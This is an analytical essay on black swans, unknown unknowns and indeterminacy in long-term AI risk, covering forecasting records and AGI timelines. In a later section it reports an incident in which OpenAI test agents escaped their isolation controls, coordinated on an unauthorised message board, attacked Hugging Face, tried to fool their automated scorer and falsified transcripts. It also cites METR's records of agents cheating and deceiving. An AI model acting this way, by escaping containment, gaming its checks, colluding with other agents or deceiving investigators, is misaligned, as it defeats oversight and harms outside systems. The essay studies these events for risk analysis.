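# Black Swans and Unknown Unknowns in Long-Term AI Risk: The Case For and Against Paying to Reduce Indeterminacy

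## Black swans, unknown unknowns and indeterminacy defined

A black swan is an event that surprises the observer, has a large effect, and looks predictable in hindsight. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the decision-maker has not thought of. The first term developed in finance and the second in engineering and defence. Both are relevant to long-term AI risk because there may be dangers that nobody has described, and because experts dispute the probabilities of the others.

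Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. An existential risk is a possible event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its prospects. If transformative AI poses such a risk, governments and companies may have to make irreversible decisions while knowing little about what could go wrong. One response is to spend money and time and postpone benefits in order to learn more first. In *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019), Christian Munthe, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, asks how an ethical theory could set any limit on these sacrifices. Understanding his problem requires distinguishing the kinds of knowledge that can be missing.

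### Taleb's criteria

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader, gave the term "black swan" its present meaning, mainly in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. He sets three conditions. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past "can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact, and people afterwards explain it in ways that make it seem to have been predictable.

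The term "black swan" is much older than the theory. The Roman poet Juvenal used it for something that does not exist, and Europeans still used it that way in the seventeenth century. Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018) recount in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* that the Dutch skipper Antony Caen reported seeing black swans in 1636, but people at home doubted him. Willem de Vlamingh settled the matter more than sixty years later by bringing specimens back from Australia, where the inhabitants already knew of the birds.

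Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, point out that only past events can meet Taleb's conditions for a black swan, because an event must already have had an extreme impact and been explained after the fact. So nobody can name a future black swan. A rare, high-impact event that someone has described in advance, but for which people have prepared little, is a grey swan. These labels are contested. Some writers called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan and others a grey one, while Taleb called it white, arguing that a global pandemic was certain to happen eventually.

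In the statistical half of his theory, Taleb also separates domains in which extremes average out, which he calls Mediocristan, from domains in which one event can outweigh all the others together, which he calls Extremistan. Height belongs to Mediocristan. If the tallest person on record, at 2.72 metres, joins 1,000 people with an average height of 1.70 metres, the average rises by about one millimetre. Wealth belongs to Extremistan. If someone with $100 billion joins 1,000 people who own $100,000 each, the newcomer holds 99.9 per cent of the total, and the average rises from $100,000 to about $100 million.

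*On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019), a guest post on the economics blog Econbrowser, also uses height as the easy case. Insurance against an extraordinarily tall person coming through the door next should be cheap, because the distribution of heights is well defined. But such bell curves are extremely rare among the risks that matter to an economy, though rainfall in Uruguay may be an exception. Hydroelectric plants supply about 60 per cent of the country's energy, and in 2014 the government insured itself against drought with an option tied to a rainfall index.

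A track record is more informative in Mediocristan than in Extremistan. A long series of observations in Mediocristan already contains events about as large as those still to come. In Extremistan, the observation that will dominate the total may not have occurred yet, so a calm record is weak evidence of safety. Taleb advises becoming robust to such events rather than trying to forecast them.

### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and Knight's uncertainty

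In February 2002 a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are things we know we know, things we know we do not know, and also unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". Engineers had used the terms since the 1950s, but the British Plain English Campaign still gave him its annual award for the most nonsensical remark by a public figure. The award was unfair, although the distinction does need to be made more precise.

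Faulkner and colleagues define an unknown as a gap in a particular person's knowledge. It is a known unknown if the person is aware of the gap when deciding, and an unknown unknown if not. Every gap has a set of candidate answers. The ones the person has consciously imagined and regards as possible make up her "subjective space of possibilities", and conventional decision theory deals only with these.

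Their running example is an American roulette wheel, which has pockets numbered 1 to 36, 0 and 00. One gambler has only heard of the European wheel, which lacks the 00, so she doesn't think of the 00 at all. Another knows both wheels but wrongly believes that this one is European, so he rules the 00 out. Both have left out a pocket where the ball can land, and either is open to a black swan if the stakes are high enough. Like the second gambler, Europeans before de Vlamingh could imagine a black swan but believed it was impossible.

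Under the strict definition, neither gambler faces an unknown unknown, because both know that they do not know the next number. Many writers on risk use the term more loosely, for any possibility that the decision-maker has not thought of. Decision theorists call this unawareness and have a formal theory of it. The looser usage is better for planning, because someone who has overlooked the 00 is just as unprepared for it whether or not she knew there was a question to ask.

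In 1921, the economist Frank Knight made a different distinction, using "risk" for situations in which people can determine numerical probabilities and "uncertainty" for those in which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known examples in 1937. He counted the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years as uncertain, the weather as only moderately uncertain, and roulette as not uncertain.

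Faulkner and colleagues observe that in nearly all the examples on Keynes's list, anyone could write down every possible answer, and only the probabilities are missing. War either breaks out or does not, and the price of copper is some number on a scale. The clearest exception is the position of private wealth-holders in 1970. That question was so open, and about so complicated a system, that the true answer might well have been one that nobody in 1937 had imagined.

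A person who follows the maximin rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. She needs no probabilities, so she can use the rule under Knight's uncertainty. But she does need the full list of outcomes, because she cannot compare a worst case that is missing from it. Santoli and Siebenbrunner therefore regard unimaginable events as a stronger form of uncertainty than Knight's, because no decision rule can take such an event into account. They concede that a person can still imagine that something unimaginable will happen and adjust her strategy, even though she cannot describe what it will be.

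### Three kinds of black swan, and whose surprise it is

Risk analysts have stretched Taleb's term to cover more ordinary failures. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge and beliefs, and divides such events into three kinds. Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger, was also a key contributor to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), which has an example of each:

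- **Unknown to everyone.** A new type of virus appears, of which no scientist had any knowledge.
- **Unknown to the analysts at hand, though others know of it.** John drinks every day from a container that normally holds water. One day the liquid is poisonous. Everyone has heard of such accidents, but John had never considered one.
- **Known, but judged negligible.** Analysts list the poisonous liquids that might get into the container and exclude one of them on physical grounds. That one turns up, because the real conditions differed from those they had assumed.

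The Association also gives cases from its own industry. Until about 1960, people accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they had used too little gas, and later trials with larger quantities showed that every hydrocarbon gas can explode in the open air. This example fits the "judged negligible" kind best, and it is uncomfortable because people had tested the possibility and still reached the wrong conclusion.

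The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 is harder to classify. A risk analyst at an oil well would obviously consider a blowout, but the combination of failures was surprising. The crew misjudged the results of pressure tests and missed the fluid entering the well, although log data showed it; the diverter system could not divert the gas; and a cutting valve failed to seal the well. An analyst who had thought of that exact sequence would probably have ignored it as too unlikely.

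Some risk analysts would reserve the term "black swan" for unknown unknowns, because they think a wider definition leads to bad risk management. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of management science and engineering, also prefers to define it narrowly, as an event that is impossible to imagine because we have known nothing like it. She distinguishes it from a "perfect storm", in which several forces combine into a disaster greater than the sum of its parts. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), she suggests that people in government and industry use both phrases too liberally after a disaster, as an excuse for poor planning. Her suspicion is reasonable, because in two of Aven's three kinds of black swan, either somebody else had the knowledge or the analysts had considered the event and got it wrong.

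Wide or narrow, the term is relative to an observer and a time. Taleb himself describes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a black swan for many people but not for those who planned them. Here is the same event for five observers, of whom only the planner is real:

| Observer | In Rumsfeld's terms | In Aven's terms | Black swan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner of the attacks | Known, apart from whether the plan would succeed | None of the three kinds | No |
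| An office worker who had never imagined an airliner as a weapon | Unknown unknown | Unknown to her, known to others | Yes |
| An official who had imagined it and dismissed it | Known unknown | Known, but judged negligible | Yes |
| An analyst who had described it and thought it a live danger | Known unknown | None of the three kinds | No: a grey swan |
| An insurer who expected some large terrorist attack within ten years | Known unknown as a type of event, unknown unknown in its details | None of the three kinds, for the type of event | Not at that level of description |

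The table has no row for Aven's "unknown to everyone", and a table about a deliberate attack never could, because the attackers always know. The insurer's case depends on how broadly one describes the event. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association similarly observes that an accident can completely surprise the managers of one oil platform but not someone who expected a major accident somewhere in the industry over the coming decade. Anyone who calls an event a black swan therefore has to specify for whom it is one and in how much detail the event is being described.

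### Epistemic indeterminacy

The distinctions that Rumsfeld, Knight and Aven draw come down to whether a decision-maker has a complete list of possible outcomes and a definite probability for each outcome on it. Epistemic indeterminacy is the state in which the evidence fixes neither the list nor the probabilities. Let Ω be the set of outcomes that could really occur, L the decision-maker's list, and P the set of probability assignments over L that the evidence leaves open. The list is incomplete when L omits some member of Ω, and the probabilities are unfixed when P has more than one member.

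Either deficit can occur without the other. If an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in a proportion that nobody knows, the list of colours is complete but the probabilities are unfixed. The reverse is less common. If one machine in 200 at a large factory fails every year from a cause the engineers have never seen before, they can assign a stable probability to "some new cause" (called a catch-all) without knowing what next year's new cause will be.

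Unfixed probabilities are visible in the calculation. If a harm would cost $100 million and the evidence is compatible with any probability from 1 to 20 per cent, the expected loss is anywhere between $1 million and $20 million. A $5 million safeguard that removes the danger altogether is a waste of money at the low end of that range and a bargain at the high end, so the person deciding can see that she has a problem. An incomplete list of outcomes is harder to notice, because the calculation gives no sign that anything is missing. The gambler who has never heard of the 00 counts 37 pockets instead of 38, and works out that a bet on a single number, which pays 35 to 1, loses 2.7 per cent of the stake on average. It actually loses 5.3 per cent, but she would not find the error by checking her arithmetic, which is correct.

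A single stated probability also does not prove that the evidence supports one. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association writes probabilities as P(A|K), the degree of belief in an event A given background knowledge K. For an ordinary coin, symmetry and long experience support a probability of 0.5 for heads. For a coin that nobody has been allowed to look at, most people would also say 0.5, but with almost no evidence for it. Keynes discussed this difference under the name "weight of evidence", meaning roughly how complete the evidence is, whatever conclusion it favours. Faulkner and colleagues warn that greater weight does not necessarily bring anyone closer to a numerical probability, because the evidence can be highly complete and still not yield one. Paying for more research may therefore not resolve indeterminacy.

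Other writers use "indeterminacy" differently. The philosopher Isaac Levi called probabilities indeterminate when a rational person's beliefs correspond to a set of probability functions rather than a single one. His notion covers unfixed probabilities but takes the list of possibilities as given. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, used the word for an open-endedness that comes from society. How a technology turns out depends on how people and institutions will behave around it, and studying the technology alone cannot settle that in advance.

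Indeterminacy also differs from what risk analysts call aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the world itself. The uncertainty about a fair die is entirely aleatoric. The person rolling it already knows every outcome and every probability, and more study will not help her predict the next throw. In other cases, more study can sometimes complete a list of outcomes or narrow a range of probabilities, and without that possibility there would be no reduction in indeterminacy to pay for.

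### Knowledge gaps, existential risk and AI

Munthe's own term, "knowledge gap", is broader than epistemic indeterminacy. Someone has a knowledge gap when they have to make a decision and don't know facts that are relevant to it. Their information may be uncertain or imprecise, or they may recognise that they are ignorant of some areas. There may also be areas of ignorance that nobody has identified yet, a possibility Munthe calls "ever-present". The definition therefore includes unknown unknowns, as well as ordinary omissions such as a price no one has looked up. In his view, every real decision involves a knowledge gap.

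The size of a knowledge gap depends on the standard used to judge outcomes. Suppose well-confirmed research puts the number of deaths from some policy between 100 and 200. This leaves a gap if the standard requires an exact number, but not if a range is enough. Epistemic indeterminacy describes only the state of the evidence. It becomes a knowledge gap when the missing outcome or probability is relevant to the choice.

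Munthe then redefines existential risk in these terms. In technical risk analysis, a risk combines a precise probability with a precise value for the outcome. He argues that an existential risk has neither. It is a knowledge gap that includes the bare possibility, or some vague likelihood, of an extremely bad and often irreversible outcome, which he calls "ultimate harm". He also thinks the usual focus on humanity reflects the bias of authors more than the concept itself, since someone who values ecosystems could define ultimate harm by their destruction. Some existential risks, such as a large meteorite, exist whatever people do. Others arise from activities that are otherwise valuable, and his examples are inventions in biotechnology and nanotechnology that get out of control. If transformative AI poses an existential risk, it belongs to this second group.

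Probabilities are hard to estimate even for AI systems already in use. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that for many systems nobody can supply a meaningful probability. Their main example is general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, tasks it was not specifically trained for. Because its uses are open-ended, developers cannot list all the misuses or tell who will be exposed and how vulnerable those people will be. Even a foreseeable misuse, such as tricking a code-writing model into producing malware, has no clear probability before the system is in wide use.

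In a companion article, *AI-Related Risk* (2024), Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati add that many AI systems are "experimental technologies", which people have too little experience operating to assess the risks. A developer could gain some experience by releasing a system to a few users first. But some risks may appear only when a whole society uses the system, and a trial becomes more dangerous as it approaches that scale.

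Their argument concerns everyday harms, such as wrong diagnoses and disinformation, and is strongest at launch. Experience with the system then narrows the gap, but less so for a successor with new abilities. For a harm that could happen only once, there will be no past cases to learn from beforehand.

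## Whether transformative AI is a black swan

Nobody can name a future black swan, but we can ask whether transformative AI would be one if it arrived in the coming decades, and for whom. Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, so an AGI that nobody used would transform very little.

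### The argument that AGI would be a black swan

Impact is the easiest of Taleb's conditions to meet, because transformative AI has an extreme impact by definition. People who think of AGI as a black swan place it in Extremistan. One extreme result, such as human extinction or permanent control of the world by a single system, could outweigh everything else that AI ever does, including job losses and self-driving cars.

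Experts take seriously the possibility that AI will have a very large impact. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 asked a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) how AI would compare with earlier technologies by 2040. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of ranking with electricity, 24 per cent with agriculture and 11 per cent with the rise of humans, leaving 30 per cent for something smaller.

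The argument that transformative AI would come as a surprise relies on the poor record of eminent people at predicting inventions. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Wilbur Wright believed that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he flew. Statistical forecasts need many past cases, but a breakthrough happens once and may come from one exceptional person. The fact that society coped with earlier automation also offers little reassurance. Taleb illustrates this with a turkey that a farmer feeds every day, whose evidence of the farmer's kindness is greatest the day before he kills it.

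Proponents of the black swan view also warn against trusting detailed scenarios. Adding details to a scenario can never make it more probable, since P(A and B) ≤ P(A), yet vivid details often make it seem more likely. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a tenth of that chance comes from the famous scenario in which a machine converts the universe into paperclips. The paperclip scenario then has a probability of 1 per cent, and the other 9 per cent comes from less famous routes, including any that nobody has described.

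The point about scenarios is sound, but the historical examples are weaker than they look, because people already knew that each event was a possibility. Wilbur Wright was trying to build a flying machine when he made his estimate, and he was wrong only about the date. Rutherford had considered atomic power and rejected it, which puts it among the events that Aven classes as known but judged negligible. The First World War is another favourite example because bond prices, which often move before a war, did not move before that one, but investors still knew that wars happen.

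### The grey swan objection

AGI is on the list too. People have described it at length and published forecasts of when it will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the panel gives an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

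One objection is that AGI is at most a grey swan. Published forecasts give a median and quartiles for it, so it does not lie outside regular expectations, at least for people who read forecasts. It would still be a black swan for someone who had never heard of it, just as the attacks of 11 September were for most office workers.

But the forecasts disagree so widely that it is fair to ask how much knowledge they contain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods for the research organisation RAND. (Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and checked it.) In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automating labour also requires businesses to adopt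 the machines, but 69 years is a very long delay. Reframing a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definitions and information.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its two authors reposted in 2026, makes a harsher criticism. If they announced an 80 per cent probability of aliens landing within ten years, they argue, nobody would act on that number without asking for the evidence. They think estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction deserve the same response, because no validated method produces them. They also think these estimates mislead policymakers by making guesses look like measurements. They do not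 oppose forecasting in general, and one of them advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and considers its work extremely valuable.

If the essay is right, the probability of extinction from AI is unfixed, and anyone who quotes a single figure for it hides that fact. But an unfixed probability does not make extinction from AI a black swan. An event only needs to have been described to be a grey swan, even if no one can give it a reliable probability, and writers have described extinction from AI many times.

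A grey swan is also something people have done little to prepare for, and AGI seems to fit that description. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, put AGI only one to four years away. If they are right, according to Sarma and colleagues, governments would have to radically speed up their preparations, or events might overtake them entirely.

Taleb's remaining condition is that people make up explanations after the event that make it seem predictable. If AGI arrived in 2035, commentators would no doubt claim that it had been predictable, but many of their explanations would date from before it arrived.

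### What may still be unforeseen

The disagreement is partly about how broadly to describe the event, as it was for the insurer who expected some large terrorist attack but not its details. Anyone who follows the subject has considered the possibility that AGI arrives this century, but they can still expect to be surprised by when it arrives, how it arrives, or which harms it does.

The arrival date of transformative AI is the least troublesome unknown. Nobody knows it, but anyone can list the possible dates, just as anyone can list the possible future prices of copper in Keynes's example. Someone surprised by the date would have assigned the wrong probabilities rather than overlooked a possibility.

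The route is more open, because researchers disagree over whether larger versions of current systems will be enough or whether AGI needs a new design. AI systems might also take over AI research and speed up their own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* includes a set of questions specifically about this possibility. Some routes have therefore been identified, but there may well be others. The term "AGI" also covers many possible systems with different strengths and weaknesses. The first one might be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so that experts could not agree on whether AGI had arrived.

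The harms are the most open-ended of all. One reason, given earlier by Zanotti and colleagues, is that developers of general-purpose AI cannot list everything people will do with it. Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast, who study management and information systems at McGill University, give another in Down To Earth. They write about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own and choose their own tools and steps. The more freedom an agent has, the more paths it can take from goal to result, and many agents running at once can pool their discoveries and divide up the work. The legal scholar Noam Kolt calls rare and catastrophic harms from AI "algorithmic black swans".

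This difference matters for planning because a government can prepare for AGI in both 2030 and 2060 without knowing which date is right, but it cannot test a safeguard against a harm that nobody has described.

### Dragon kings

Some extreme events are preceded by warning signs. Didier Sornette, who studies crises and crashes, argues that many supposed black swans are really "dragon kings", events that are extremely large (the "king") and have a different origin from the other events in the same system (the "dragon"). In many systems, the same process produces small and large events, so a huge event starts out looking like any other. But a dragon king comes from an additional mechanism, such as a feedback loop or a tipping point, and is even larger than the pattern of the other events would suggest. Researchers have found statistical signs of dragon kings in the radiation released by the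 worst nuclear accidents and in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

The mechanism may leave traces before the event. A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuates more widely, which someone monitoring it can notice. People can also create a dragon king by suppressing smaller events. If firefighters put out every forest fire, dead wood builds up until a fire starts that they cannot control.

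In AI, an obvious candidate for such a mechanism is the automation of AI research. If AI systems did much of this research, they would help build better systems, which could then do even more of it. Sarma and colleagues argue that the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and sudden jumps is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

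AI developers can best measure this, but competition gives them reasons not to share the figures. A sudden jump in AI could therefore be a dragon king for a company that had watched it build up and a black swan for everyone else.

Sornette's approach has a weakness when applied to AGI. Statisticians identify dragon kings by comparing them with many other events in the same system, and they check warning signs against past cases. The smaller the share of dragon kings a warning system flags in advance, the closer its users are to facing black swans. For the first arrival of AGI, there are no past cases from which to calculate that share. Someone could watch the right feedback loop and still not know what level should cause alarm.

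### Black swans in an unchanging world

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that people can be surprised even when the world does not change, if they misjudge how likely events are and how good or bad they would be. Their example is the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours. The US government's measure of the bank's ability to bear losses did not change during those three days, and they argue that only investors' perception of the firm did. The example is not ideal, because a bank depends on its investors' confidence, so the change in their perception also changed the bank's real situation.

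A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated decisions. A person in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s,a), and moves to another state with a probability that depends on s and a. Lee and colleagues compare the real process with a distorted copy in the person's head, which has the same states and actions but different rewards and probabilities.

The distortions come from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. Suppose someone faces a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and can insure against it for $15. Most people would buy the insurance, even though it costs $5 more than the expected loss of $10.

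Let p(s,a) be the real probability of reaching state s and taking action a there, and mark the person's distorted versions with a dagger. Informally, the pair (s,a) is a black swan when

- p†(s,a) = 0 although p(s,a) is small and greater than 0, so she thinks it impossible and it is not;
- R†(s,a) > R(s,a), so she also thinks it would be better than it really would be.

Neither condition involves a change in the world. Whether the distortions lead to worse decisions depends on how complicated the situation is. With a single step, the best action in the distorted copy is also the best in reality, because the distortion stretches the rewards without changing their order. The same is true over many steps if there are only two states. Lee and colleagues prove that the best plans can differ with three states and two steps. They infer that the problem gets worse with more states and steps, which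 is plausible, but a proof for one small case does not establish it.

The paper's main theorem has more bearing on the value of research. As the process runs longer, the person's estimates approach the distorted copy of the world in her head, not the real world. The gap between the two has a minimum size that depends on how badly she distorts the rewards, how many black swans there are, and how likely they are. If this is a fair model of people who forecast AI, experience alone will not correct them, and they could be surprised repeatedly even if AI had been advancing at a steady rate.

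The model assumes that the person's list of states is complete. If a state is missing, Lee and colleagues add it with a probability of zero, so that it has no effect on her decisions. This is right about behaviour, because a roulette player who has never heard of the 00 will place the same bets as one who has ruled it out. But using zero for both players hides a difference in the help they need. The player who has ruled out the 00 needs evidence about it, while the other needs somebody to mention it.

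### How far forecasters have been surprised

The best check on forecasts of AI is a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The organisers' report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that now have answers. Four of the outcomes concern AI, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to them.

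| What happened | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

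If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, events she rates at 2.3 per cent happen about once in 43 times. So the Olympiad result was a large surprise for the superforecasters and a smaller one for the experts. But the four outcomes are not independent evidence, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress in language models would have got all of them wrong.

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, sixty times the actual amount.

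Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that predicts no change does well under those conditions, but its success is little evidence of how it would do in a bad year. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with any particular view of existential risk, so siding with the forecasters who were right about mathematics tests would not settle the argument about extinction.

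More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public. The Institute reports that before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was about twenty minutes short of the experts'.

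In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the AI progress of the previous eighteen months (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd says he did too. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. When they predicted something within six months, a reader who allowed six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

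Forecast dates have also changed, mostly moving earlier across surveys, prediction markets and computer models. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project stresses that it revises in both directions, and Sarma and colleagues note that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later.

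One of the clearest misses was about AI's ability to forecast. The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Silver's estimate was much too long. By July 2026 an analysis suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* think that AI forecasters are still worse than the top humans at conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won an election.

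None of these misses is an unknown unknown. The Olympiad medal had its own question in 2022, so every participant had estimated its probability. Those estimates were too low, and anyone who relied on them would have been badly prepared. But forecasters can raise a low estimate as evidence comes in, which they can't do for an event nobody has thought of, because there is no estimate to revise.

Tournaments cannot show how many such events there are, because organisers can only score questions that somebody wrote. The record is strong evidence that probabilities for AI are poorly determined, but almost no evidence about whether the list of outcomes is complete. To learn whether it is, we have to take an event that happened and find out who, if anyone, had described it beforehand.

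### The Hugging Face incident

An event in July 2026 makes such a check possible. During internal tests of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

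METR, an organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The testers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The counts are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

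People had warned of this type of event. A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had considered whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. For the same project, METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both exceeding the task and some form of deception. Cheating on tests was especially familiar, since METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations.

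Some security specialists say they had seen similar things years before. Snehal Antani, whose company Horizon3.ai builds AI agents for cybersecurity, says in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that an early prototype got out of his co-founder's home network in 2019 and began scanning other systems. He dismisses the AI companies' alarm as "fear-mongering". Taleb's condition about hindsight is a reason to be wary of Antani's account, because he gave it after the event. One prototype getting out of a home network is also very different from 700 agents attacking a company together.

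The most specific warnings were inside OpenAI. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the company discovered a serious compromise of an internal service, took it offline and made repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report says that incident-response managers had not understood the significance of the messages and admits that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several of the signs and failed to act on them.

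So within one company, one team had observed the behaviour while the people who needed to know were unprepared. Blanchette and Vaast point out in Down To Earth that researchers have documented this pattern in organisations for fifty years. Warnings are scattered across departments, and each one that isn't followed by harm makes the danger seem more acceptable. They distinguish knowing that a failure is possible from testing for it.

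Other features of the incident do seem to have been new. The clearest record of them is *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), in which Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had got wrong: the number of agents, the volume of messages, the agents' aim, their willingness to help one another, and their attempts to falsify the records of their own actions. She formed her expectations before she had seen the evidence but after the incident had become public, so she already knew that an attack had taken place.

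Her five surprises are not all of the same kind. The messages were news to her, but the team at OpenAI already knew about them. METR had considered tampering with records before July. Its scale for grading deception extended to resisting an active human investigation, but none of the 44 incidents included an effective attempt to erase evidence. The July agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, but METR found no case of an agent successfully altering a record afterwards.

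The best candidate for an unknown unknown is the cooperation among agents. Hundreds of them divided up a long project, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Cotra calls this "peer altruism". Six months earlier, the typical publicly documented case was a single agent that altered a test or looked up its answers. Neither METR's earlier assessment nor OpenAI's account of the signals before July mentions hundreds of agents making sacrifices for a common purpose. That is only weak evidence that nobody had described it, because the literature on the subject is large and includes fiction.

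The incident would fail Taleb's test anyway, because its impact was not extreme. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says that none of its customers' data was affected. The incident matters because of what it suggests about larger events, and the specialists disagree about what that is. Antani sees an old problem. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway to a full takeover by AI, judging by the agents' motives and how far they got. She also points out that these agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Future agents might hide better, and observers could then miss the chance to add such incidents to their lists.

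## How to reason about possibilities nobody has listed

After the Hugging Face incident, anyone who kept a list of dangers from AI could add large-scale cooperation among agents. It is harder to decide how probable the new danger is and what to do with the probabilities already assigned to the others. Decision theorists and statisticians have tried reserving some probability for unlisted possibilities, adjusting the old probabilities after a discovery, and using past discoveries to estimate how soon the next one will come.

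### Why probability needs a complete list

If exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities add up to 1. Someone who lists only A and B therefore has no probability left for C. If she later thinks of C, she has to take its probability from A, B or both, and the laws of probability do not determine how much to take from each.

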